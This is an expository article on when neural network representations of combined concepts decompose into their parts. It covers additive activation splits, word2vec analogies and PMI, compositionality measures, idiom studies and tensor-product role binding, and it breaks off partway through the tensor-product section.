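# Compositionality in neural representations: when a combined concept is the union of its parts and when it is not

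## What it means to represent a combined concept by its parts

A system of representation is compositional when the whole depends in a regular way on the parts and on how they fit together. English is mostly compositional, so a person who knows the words "yellow" and "shovel", and knows how adjectives attach to nouns, understands "yellow shovel" on first hearing. Artificial neural networks also have to represent endless combinations, but they use numbers instead of words, and nobody designs the code they learn in training. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a network's code for "yellow shovel" consists of a code for "yellow" plus a code for "shovel".

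The question goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a theory of the mind should explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbol systems explain this easily, because the symbol for the whole thought contains the symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule can rearrange them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network of simple connected units does not guarantee this ability unless it implements a symbol system. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) describes this dispute as a staple of the 1980s and cites a 1991 reply by Paul Smolensky, who built a working scheme for encoding structured objects in vectors. That debate was about what networks could do in principle, whereas researchers can now examine how trained networks represent combined concepts.

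### Activations, directions and latents

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes updated lists from the ones it receives. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point, so one can add two activations, subtract them or measure the angle between them.

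A direction is a vector in activation space whose presence in an activation signals a concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, one for each concept present. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, point out that *k* concepts such as colour, shape and size, each taking *n* values, would then need only *n* times *k* vectors to represent *n* to the power *k* combinations. For example, sixty vectors would be enough to represent the million combinations of six concepts with ten values each.

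A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, where a reading of one concept picks up a little of every other concept present whose direction overlaps with it.

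Directions in superposition do not line up with the individual numbers in an activation, so researchers train a second, small network to find them. This network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is trained to reproduce an activation accurately as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and the latents switched on for an input form its active set. Latents are products of the autoencoder's training, so a given latent may or may not match a feature, meaning a concept that the model itself represents.

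A model may not use a direction or latent that researchers find in it, so they test for use in two common ways. In ablation, they remove a component of the network, or subtract part of an activation, and check whether the behaviour changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activation, such as the direction for "blue" minus the direction for "red", and check whether the model now treats a red object as blue. Researchers also use ablation to find circuits, which are subsets of the network's components that suffice for a behaviour, such as turning a word into capitals.

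### Three meanings of "union"

Someone who claims that a network represents "blue square" as the union of "blue" and "square" may mean any of the following:

- The vectors add. The activation for "blue square" equals a baseline plus a contribution from "blue" plus a contribution from "square".
- The active sets unite. The latents that are on for "blue square" are exactly those that are on for "blue" together with those that are on for "square".
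- The circuits unite. The components that suffice for the combined task are those that suffice for one part of it together with those that suffice for the other.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, but none of them follows from the rest.

Even when the vectors for "blue" and "square" add perfectly, a sparse autoencoder can represent the sum either with one latent for each part or with a single latent that points along the sum. If blue squares are common in the data, the pressure to use few latents favours the single latent, and the active set then includes neither part's latent. The active set for a combined concept can also be the exact union of its parts' active sets when the vectors don't add, because an active set shows which latents are on but not how strongly. For example, the latent for "blue" might come on at strength 5 next to circles and at strength 2 next to squares.

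A circuit spans many layers, so circuits can combine differently from the activations at any one layer. Suppose a model must answer "yes" only to blue squares. The activation at some early layer may be a clean sum of "blue" and "square", but a later component has to detect that both are present, and that component belongs to neither the circuit for recognising blue nor the circuit for recognising squares. Conversely, a combination may use only components from the two part circuits and still not produce a sum, because the circuits share a component whose output is not proportional to its input.

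A model may also add its parts without the researcher's tool detecting it. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, found this in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space. They took bird photographs labelled for colour and size, and used the average activation over all photographs of a concept as its direction. They then trained a linear model to predict whether a photograph showed a given pair of concepts from its scores for the single concepts. Its mean average precision was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation without labels, and 0.45 for random directions. The principal component directions for "white birds" and "small birds" each picked out suitable photographs, but their sum did not pick out small white birds. The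 test is indirect, because it uses scores that a linear model can reweight, but it gives a good reason to check how a set of directions was found before concluding that the model doesn't add its parts.

### Splitting an activation into parts and a remainder

The claim about vectors is the easiest to make exact. Take two factors, such as colour and shape, record an activation for every combination of a colour *a* with a shape *b*, and write each activation as

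$$\varphi(a,b) = \mu + h_a + h_b + h_{ab}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations. The colour term $h_a$ is the average activation over everything of colour *a*, minus $\mu$, and the shape term $h_b$ is defined the same way for shape *b*. The interaction term $h_{ab}$ is what remains of the activation after subtracting the other three terms. Statisticians call this split a functional ANOVA, for "analysis of variance". Composition is additive when the interaction term is zero for every combination.

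An example with activations of only two numbers keeps the arithmetic in view.

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| blue | (1, 1) | (1, 5) |

Going from the red circle to the blue circle changes the activation by (−2, 0), and going from the red circle to the red square changes it by (0, 2). If colour and shape add, applying both changes to the red circle should give the blue square's activation, which would be (1, 3). The blue square is actually at (1, 5). A steering vector computed from the circles would miss by the same amount, since adding (−2, 0) to the red square also gives (1, 3).

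In the split, the mean $\mu$ is (2, 2.5). The two red activations average (3, 2), so the red term is (1, −0.5) and the blue term is (−1, 0.5). The two circles average (2, 1), so the circle term is (0, −1.5) and the square term is (0, 1.5). Adding the blue and square terms to the mean gives (1, 4.5), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5) for the blue square. The red circle has the same remainder, and the red square and the blue circle have (0, −0.5). These remainders are the interaction terms, and each has size 0.5, although the prediction above missed by 2. The prediction was computed from three cells, so the whole error appeared in the fourth, while the split spreads it evenly over all four.

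The average squared distance of the four activations from their mean is 3.75. Colour accounts for 1.25 of this, shape for 2.25 and the interaction for 0.25, or about 7% of the variance. The three figures add up exactly because the terms are orthogonal when averaged over the full table. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a three-factor version on prompts about months in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, and stress that the split is an exact identity.

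The split works for any network and any table of activations, so the findings concern how large the interaction term is, how it is organised, and whether the model uses it. Arora and colleagues test whether the model uses it by ablation, subtracting one interaction term from the activation at one layer and then running the rest of the model. Removing some terms at certain layers cut accuracy sharply, while removing others with equally clear geometric structure made hardly any difference.

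### What the size of the interaction term depends on

The 7% figure depends on the whole table, so adding cells or weighting them differently can change it even if the original four activations stay the same. If we add triangles, with the red one at (3, 2) and the blue one at (1, 2), the interaction term of the blue square grows from 0.5 to about 0.67 and the share of variance rises to nearly 8%. If we instead keep the original four cells but make nine in ten objects red, and weight the averages accordingly, the interaction term of the blue square is 0.9, that of the red square is 0.1 in size, and the share of variance drops to about 5%.

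For this reason *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanations of model predictions, defines the decomposition relative to a reference distribution in which the factors vary independently. The decomposition is also unique under independence, according to *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025). Factors in ordinary text aren't independent (yellow bananas appear far more often than blue ones), so experimenters prefer artificial prompts that cover every combination equally. Missing combinations do even more harm, because if the data contain no blue squares, an additive fit reproduces the other three cells perfectly no matter where the blue square would have been.

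The miss of 2 is more robust because it depends only on those four activations. It is the effect of changing colour for squares minus the effect for circles. For quantities that vary continuously, the counterpart is a derivative. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) grades the interaction of two variables by their cross-derivatives. When the second-order cross-derivative is zero everywhere, the contributions of the two variables add. This definition concerns the process that produces images from objects, so it does not apply directly to measurements of activations, but the idea is the same.

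Layer and token position also matter. Most language models process text from left to right, so in "red square" the activation at "red" is computed before the model processes the noun. The shape term and the interaction term are therefore both exactly zero there, and the two words can interact only at "square" or later.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the activations of English words by word and by grammatical class in six language models. They used words such as "walk" that occur both as a noun and as a verb, and nouns that occur both as a subject and as an object. The interaction between word and class made up less than 1% of the variance between the word-in-class averages at the input layer, but at the deepest layer it made up 10% to 24% for noun against verb and 5% to 9% for subject against object. The interaction also carried information about a word's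 class. After removing both the word's own term and the direction that separates the two classes in general, the researchers could still train a classifier to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the largest models, where chance is 50%.

Those percentages again depend on what is included in the total. Most of the variation among tokens comes from the particular sentence, and when Houghton and colleagues included that variation, the interaction's share fell to between 2% and 8%. They also had to keep noise out of the interaction term. Each average is based on a limited number of sentences, typically fifteen to twenty, and the interaction, as the remainder, includes every error in the terms before it. They therefore divided the sentences into two halves, computed the interaction term in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates, so that errors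 peculiar to one half cancel on average. In simulated data with no interaction, this measure was practically zero.

Rescaling can mislead more subtly, by introducing an interaction where there was none. Suppose we move the blue square to (1, 3), so that the table is a pure sum, and then divide each activation by its length, as CLIP-style models typically do with their outputs. The red circle becomes (0.95, 0.32), the blue square becomes (0.32, 0.95), and the red square and the blue circle both become (0.71, 0.71). The additive prediction for the blue square is now (0.47, 1.10), which is wrong, and an interaction term accounts for about 3% of the variance. This happens because the length of a sum depends on both parts, so dividing by it makes the contribution of "blue" depend on its partner.

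Dividing each dimension by its own constant is less drastic. It can't create an interaction where there was none, but it changes the shares. If both dimensions of the original example are scaled to equal variance, the 7% becomes less than 5%. Houghton and colleagues rescale this way because a few outsized dimensions in transformers (the standard architecture for language models) would otherwise dominate the result.

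Even a carefully measured interaction term may not reflect anything special about the combination. Neural networks contain non-linear steps, and a common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that receives 1 for "blue" and 1 for "square", subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU gives 1 for the blue square and 0 for the other three combinations. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class contributed independently. The networks with ReLU units still showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although its median share was only about half a per cent in the widest networks. A purely linear network cannot develop an interaction, because a linear map preserves sums. A small interaction term in a language model is therefore roughly what one should expect from the architecture alone.

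### Compositional without adding

Addition is one rule of combination among many, and a representation that breaks it may follow another. Andreas proposed a measure that leaves the rule open. The researcher supplies an analysis of each input into parts, such as (blue, square), and chooses a composition rule and a distance. An optimiser then looks for the part vectors that, once combined by the rule, come closest to the actual activations. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

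$$\mathrm{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f(d_i)\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the activation for input *i*, $\hat f(d_i)$ is the best reconstruction from its parts, and $\delta$ is the distance. An error of zero means that the parts determine the whole exactly under that rule. In the red-and-blue example, with addition as the rule and squared distance, the error is 0.25, the same number as the variance of the interaction term. With another rule it may be smaller.

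The kind of rule must be restricted in advance. Andreas shows that if every input has an analysis of its own, some rule always achieves zero error, because a rule could just list each combination with its activation. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), which applies the measure to phrases in language models, therefore searches for the best rule within a given family of functions. The raw error also needs a point of comparison, because some representations are easier to decompose than others whatever the parts. *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning* (Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm, 2019) divides the raw error by the error for randomly assigned attributes.

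Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, take the opposite course. They allow any rule and charge for complicated ones. Their measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object, and they define the compositionality of a collection of activations *Z* as

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

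The numerator is the complexity of the activations, which is high when they express many different things. *W* stands for "sentences", strings of discrete symbols in a private language that describes the activations as briefly as possible. The denominator is the length of the program that turns those sentences back into activations, including the correction of its errors. A large ratio means that a simple rule generates a rich set of activations. A lookup table scores badly because it needs a separate entry for every sentence. For sentences of three symbols from a vocabulary of a hundred, that is a million entries, whereas a rule that gives each symbol a vector and joins the vectors end to end needs only a hundred vectors. Elmoznino and colleagues explicitly allow rules between these extremes, in which pairs of symbols interact. These rules are longer, so they lower the score, but they don't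 disqualify the representation.

The two definitions also differ in where the parts come from. Andreas takes them from the researcher's analysis of the input, while Elmoznino and colleagues use whichever parts give the best compression of the activations, so a network could be compositional in terms no human had thought of.

A representation can be compositional without being additive, for example when it multiplies its parts. If ten colours and ten shapes are each numbered from 1 to 10, and the activation is the product of the two numbers, the interaction term in the two-factor split carries 12% of the variance. If both scales run from −4.5 to 4.5 instead, the colour and shape terms vanish and the interaction carries all of the variance, so by the additive test the parts contribute nothing. Yet twenty numbers and the multiplication rule still reproduce all hundred activations exactly, which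 is a far shorter description than a table of a hundred entries. Someone who saw an eleventh colour with a single shape could also work out its activation with the other nine shapes. Tensor products use the same principle, multiplying a vector for a word by a vector for its position in a structure.

A large interaction term therefore shows only that the parts do not combine by addition. To show that a network stores a combination the way a speaker stores "kick the bucket", with no regular route from the words to the meaning, one would have to establish that no simple rule predicts the activation. This is hard to prove because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. For learned systems, Elmoznino and colleagues estimated only a simpler version of their ratio, in which the sentences are given. Their theory also covers only discrete parts and gives smoothly varying representations low scores.

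Addition is of special interest because it suits simple classifiers. Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on some combinations of concepts can recognise every concept in all the others only if the activations are sums of one vector per concept and changes in different concepts are perpendicular. The proof assumes that concepts have two values, that the classifier is trained by a standard method, and that it gives identical probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations it learned from. They call this last condition an idealisation. The activations of real models are far from exact sums. In the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, sums of per-concept vectors explained between 40% and 60% of the variance, after a transformation that gives all directions equal weight. A random baseline explained 12% to 42%, depending on the dataset. The models whose activations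 were closer to sums were also better at recognising concepts in combinations that the classifiers had not seen.

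## Word vectors and phrases: when meanings add

The best-known example of meanings that add comes from word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013. Word2vec is a small network that learns one fixed vector for each word by predicting which words occur near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", although nobody designed the training to produce this. The four words fill a two-by-two table like the one for colours and shapes, with royalty and gender as the factors, and the calculation predicts the fourth cell from the other three.

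In 2016 the linguist Tal Linzen pointed out a flaw in the standard test of such analogies. The test chose the word nearest to the computed point but excluded the three input words. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king". "Queen" is a close neighbour of "king", so if subtracting "man" and adding "woman" hardly moves the point, "queen" will be the nearest remaining word whichever direction the point moves. The famous examples are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and an independent reason to expect addition is useful.

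### How independence turns into addition

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its appearances in the context of other words. Training pushes the dot product of the vector for a word *w* and the context vector for a word *c* towards a constant plus their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more frequent a word *c* is near a word *w* than in text generally. The few hundred numbers in a word's vector summarise its PMI with every word in the vocabulary. If this compression preserves sums, word vectors add whenever the PMI values do.

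PMI is the logarithm of a frequency ratio, so adding PMI values multiplies the ratios. Suppose "mustard" is four times as frequent near "hot" as in text generally, and three times as frequent near "dog". Adding the two PMI values then predicts that "mustard" is twelve times as frequent near "hot dog", which is right if each word affects its surroundings independently of the other. If the true figure is sixty, the sum is too low by log 5. For "leash" the sum would be too high, because the word is common near "dog" but not near "hot dog".

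Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, write out the whole error. Take two words *a* and *b*, and a single word *w\** that could replace them, as "king" could replace "man" and "royal". Then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_*,c) = \mathrm{PMI}(a,c) + \mathrm{PMI}(b,c) + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(c\mid w_*)}{p(c\mid a,b)}}_{\text{substitution error}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(a,b\mid c)}{p(a\mid c)\,p(b\mid c)} - \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}_{\text{dependence error}}$$

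The substitution error is zero if *w\** has exactly the same distribution of context words as the pair. The dependence error compares how strongly *a* and *b* are associated near *c* with how strongly they are associated overall. It corresponds to the interaction term and equals log 5 in the "mustard" example. It is zero if the two words are independent both overall and near every context word.

This equation is an identity, so it holds for any text. An earlier derivation by Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) needed much stronger assumptions. "Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity" assumes that all words are equally frequent, whereas real word frequencies are extremely unequal. It also assumes that word2vec learns a true conditional probability distribution and that joint probabilities of more than two words are zero, neither of which holds in practice, according to Allen and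 Hospedales. Their own account still assumes that word2vec's compression roughly preserves sums. They also warn that a large discrepancy between PMI values may shrink to almost nothing when compressed to a few hundred dimensions, so two vectors can seem to add even when the underlying statistics do not.

Allen and Hospedales explain the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" by treating the steps from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" as both adding "royal". *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) disputes this explanation. For the vectors to satisfy the analogy, the ratio of every context word's frequency near "king" to its frequency near "queen" must equal the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman". Taking logarithms turns these equal ratios into equal differences, so the vectors form a parallelogram.

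Equal ratios would arise if words were bundles of attributes, each of which multiplies the frequency of a context word by its own factor. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this assumption. Suppose royalty makes "gown" five times as frequent and femininity makes it four times as frequent. Relative to its frequency near "man", "gown" is then 5 times as frequent near "king", 4 times near "woman" and 20 times near "queen". Calculating king − man + woman with these raw ratios gives 5 − 1 + 4 = 8 for "queen" instead of 20, while the same calculation with their logarithms is exact. The two attributes therefore interact strongly on the raw scale but not at all on the logarithmic scale.

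Korchinski and colleagues prove the general version. With *d* yes-or-no attributes, vectors built from logarithms need at most *d* + 1 dimensions and satisfy every analogy exactly. Vectors built from raw ratios have extra dimensions that encode products of attributes, such as royal times feminine, and analogies deteriorate as more of these dimensions are included. On co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and Mikolov's set of 19,544 analogies, the logarithmic version was more accurate. They define accuracy with every word in the vocabulary as a candidate answer, which avoids the flaw of the original test.

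Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" to zero in the Wikipedia data, one family of analogies at a time, and accuracy hardly fell. According to their theory, this is because the position of "queen" relative to "king" depends mostly on how each word co-occurs with all the other words, rather than on how often the two appear together. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the co-occurrence table, and the deleted pairs make up only 256 of those entries. The theory leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", whose counts combine the co-occurrences of their different meanings.

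### Attributes that lie on a curve

Many attributes, such as the time of year, are continuous rather than yes-or-no. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the number of times two months co-occur in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry arranges the vectors of the twelve months in a closed loop. The loop's two largest components form a circle, and smaller components add ripples. Historical years, which have a beginning and an end, form an open, bent curve. The same shapes appear in the activations of large language models.

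Vector addition works poorly for analogies between words whose vectors lie on a circle. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, "one month later" is a rotation, so no single vector can be added to every month to give the next. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so February minus January plus July lands nearest to June rather than August.

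Months can still combine additively with other attributes, because an additive split gives each month its own vector, and those twelve vectors may form any shape. Karkada and colleagues show that the months still form a circle in a model that also has yes-or-no attributes, which support ordinary analogies. An interaction appears only when one splits the month itself into a starting month and an interval.

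A linear readout can recover a year from its vector even when the vectors for successive years lie along a curve. Karkada and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of components the readout uses roughly halves its squared error. A successful linear readout therefore does not show that equal steps in meaning are equal steps in the vectors.

The circle is as robust as the parallelogram. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia data, the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional vectors. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

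### Rebuilding unseen combinations

None of this tells us how much of a typical embedding is additive, where an embedding is the vector for a whole item such as a word or a sentence. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, measured this with a test in two steps on three kinds of data:

- For sentences, they took 2,458 requests to a dialogue system, such as a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark. Each carries three or four labels from a list of 47 concepts, including location, theatre name and genre. The embeddings came from a small version of SBERT (a network for comparing sentences), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Llama-2-7B, none of which is recent any more.
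- For a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, they used a million film ratings. The embeddings represented 6,040 viewers by the films they liked, and the attributes were gender, age and occupation.
- For words, they compared word2vec vectors with lists of suffixes and with vectors learned from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings.

The first step is to test whether attributes and embeddings are linearly related at all. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of attributes and a weighted sum of embedding dimensions that correlate as strongly as possible, then the next such pair, and so on. Because this search can find correlations even in unrelated data, Guo and colleagues repeated it with the attributes shuffled among the items. The real correlations were higher in every case they tested (they skipped Llama because its embeddings are so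 large). For film viewers, the leading correlations were about three times those of the shuffled data, and they grew by a factor of about 1.5 between early and late training.

The second step tests addition more directly. It leaves out one item, fits a vector to each attribute using the remaining items, and predicts the missing item's embedding by adding the vectors of its attributes. The predictions were best for film viewers, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true embedding (1 means the same direction), and the true embedding was the nearest one 94% of the time. However, each viewer embedding was an average over everyone of a given gender and age group, and there were only fourteen such averages.

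The sentence embeddings were also averages, one for each of the 90 combinations of concepts in the data. The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time for SBERT, 57% for OpenAI's model and 52% for Llama, compared with 4% to 5% for shuffled labels. The cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.78 for SBERT and OpenAI's model and 0.94 for Llama, but Llama's embeddings all point in similar directions, so even shuffled labels gave 0.82. To correct for this, we can measure how far the real prediction raises the cosine from its shuffled value towards 1. It covers 56% of that distance for SBERT and OpenAI's model and 65% for Llama.

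Predictions were worst for single words. Guo and colleagues predicted the vectors of 278 words with several suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "-y" and "-ly", but the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was only 0.44. The squared error was 39.9, compared with 43.9 for the best of the shuffled versions. A root and its suffixes account for only part of a word's vector.

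Guo and colleagues also repeated the sentence test at every layer of SBERT:

| SBERT layer | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Share of distance to 1 covered | Correct combination in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 49% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 52% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 58% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 65% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 66% | 62% |
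| 6 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 56% | 59% |

They stress the sharp fall in cosine similarity at the last layer and attribute it to specialisation for the training task. But most of that fall comes from the embeddings spreading out, since the shuffled cosine falls even further. The share of the distance covered drops only from 66% to 56%.

At layer 0, the model's input, a sentence embedding is little more than the average of its word vectors, and the words have not yet influenced one another. Even so, addition covers only half the distance. The shortfall must come mainly from the labels, because "location" may stand for Newark or any other city, and the rest of the wording has no label. The residual in this test therefore does not measure interaction alone. Guo and colleagues concede that missing or badly defined concepts can look like failures of addition, and mention that a theatre's name may reveal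 its location.

For the effect of training they used saved versions of BERT, an older language model:

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Share of distance to 1 covered | Correct combination in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 47% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 46% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 47% | 44% |
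| 2,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 49% | 48% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that compositionality increases steadily with training. But the gain measured against shuffled labels appears by 20,000 steps and then stays roughly flat. The untrained network also picked out the correct combination as often as the network trained for a million steps. A random network probably mixes its input words almost linearly, and requests about the same concepts share words, so some additive structure is present before training.

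### Hot dogs and noble gases

Idioms break the independence condition by definition. The words "funeral" and "widow" are more likely to appear near "kick the bucket" than the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" would suggest. The same holds for many noun compounds, such as "hot dog". If a language model represents such phrases properly, its representation of a phrase should differ most from the sum of its words' representations for the phrases people find least compositional.

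Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig tested this in 2022 in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, using BERT, two of its successors (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and GPT-2. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text, split each into two parts, such as "green eggs" and "and ham", and fitted a rule to predict the vector *r* of the phrase *x* from those of its parts *a* and *b*:

$$r(x) \approx \alpha_1\, r(a) + \alpha_2\, r(b) + \beta$$

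Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are single numbers and $\beta$ is a fixed vector. In most cases this weighted sum predicted the phrase better than either plain addition or a small but far more flexible neural network. The right-hand part usually had the larger weight. In BERT, the weights were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right.

A phrase's compositionality score was the cosine between its predicted and actual vectors. Some scores make sense. Names of people, places and organisations scored lower than other phrases in all but one of the versions tested. In one version of RoBERTa, "Dr. Volgelstein" was among the most predictable names and "Alexander Hamilton" among the least, as one would expect if the model had learned something about Hamilton that neither of his names carries alone. But "of September" was also among the least predictable phrases of its type, although it is not an idiom.

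To compare the scores with human judgement, Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, for example "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three people rated about a thousand phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The correlations between these ratings and the models' scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. In matched pairs where the raters judged the idiom less compositional, the most successful version gave the idiom the lower score 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

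The models did no better at identifying which part of a phrase matters more. The raters thought "gas" contributes more to "noble gas", whereas RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble". Agreement with the raters ranged from 44% to 53% across the models, which is again close to guessing.

In these models, departures from addition barely correlated with idiomaticity. The raters disagreed somewhat (their agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect), but too little to explain correlations this low. The measure may be too blunt. A cosine over the whole vector is affected by everything that makes a phrase hard to predict, and an idiomatic meaning could occupy a small part of the vector that barely changes the cosine. The interaction between a word and its grammatical class, which Houghton and colleagues measured, was similarly small but still carried usable information. The phrases also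 had no surrounding sentence, and "kick the bucket" on its own can mean kicking an actual bucket.

More recent models do show additive structure in phrases whose meaning is a plain conjunction. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to eight billion parameters about pairs of British electoral wards, using single relations such as "west of" and combinations such as "west of and far from". The representations of the combinations had a compositional structure, judged by cosine similarity, in most of the models but not in the Mistral models, which also generalised worse to new wordings and regions. These combinations are the easy case because both relations hold whenever the combination does. The result therefore does not show whether newer models depart from addition where the meaning requires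 it, as in "hot dog".

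## Who did what to whom: binding words to roles

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words but describe different events. If a network represented a sentence by adding one vector for each word, both sentences would have the same activation, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Addition fails here even though every word keeps its ordinary meaning, unlike in "hot dog", where the phrase means something its words don't.

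A network that distinguishes the two sentences must record which noun is the subject and which is the object. Researchers call this binding. Lists also require it, because 2, 1, 7 differs from 2, 7, 1 only in which number occupies which position.

### Multiplying a word by its role

Paul Smolensky worked out a solution in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats a structure as a set of fillers that occupy roles. In the first sentence, "actor" fills the subject role and "chef" fills the object role. Each filler has a vector *f* and each role has a vector *r*. The tensor product of the two, written *f* ⊗ *r*, contains every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these products:

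$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Suppose "actor" is (1, 2) and "chef" is (3, 1). Their plain sum is (4, 3) in both sentences. Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1), and leave out the verb. If we write each tensor product as a small table, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role, "the actor will see the chef" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

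and "the chef will see the actor" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations, and we can also work out who did what. Each role has an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with every other role vector. The subject's unbinding vector is (1, −1). Multiplying the first table by it subtracts the second column from the first and gives (1, 2), the vector for "actor". The same operation on the second table gives (3, 1), the vector for "chef". The object's unbinding vector is (0, 1), which picks out the second column.

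Reading out the subject with its own role vector, (1, 0), does not work here because the two role vectors overlap. Multiplying either table by (1, 0) gives (4, 3), the sum of both nouns. The unbinding vectors exactly cancel this interference from superposition.

Exact unbinding requires that no role vector be a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions are therefore enough for two roles, but adding a role for the verb would require a third dimension. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (2017) explains that when there are more roles than dimensions, a pseudo-inverse can still recover the fillers approximately.

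If each role vector has a single 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, every role gets a separate block of numbers, like the boxes on a form. Smolensky shows that most earlier schemes for storing structures in networks were special cases of this kind. In the general scheme, every number can help represent every constituent. A filler can also be a bound structure, so the scheme can represent a clause inside a clause. The drawback is size, since 64 numbers per filler and 64 per role already make 4,096 products.

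### One representation, two ways to count its parts

Whether a tensor product contains an interaction term depends on what we count as a part. Suppose first that word and role are separate factors, and put the four combinations of "actor" and "chef" with subject and object into a table. Writing $\bar f$ for the average filler vector and $\bar r$ for the average role vector, the split into a mean, two single-factor terms and an interaction term is

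$$f\otimes r=\bar f\otimes\bar r+(f-\bar f)\otimes\bar r+\bar f\otimes(r-\bar r)+(f-\bar f)\otimes(r-\bar r)$$

The last term, the interaction, accounts for only 9% of the variance with the numbers above, while word and role account for about 45% each. But only the interaction distinguishes the two sentences. Both contain the same two words and the same two roles, so the other terms add up to the same total in each.

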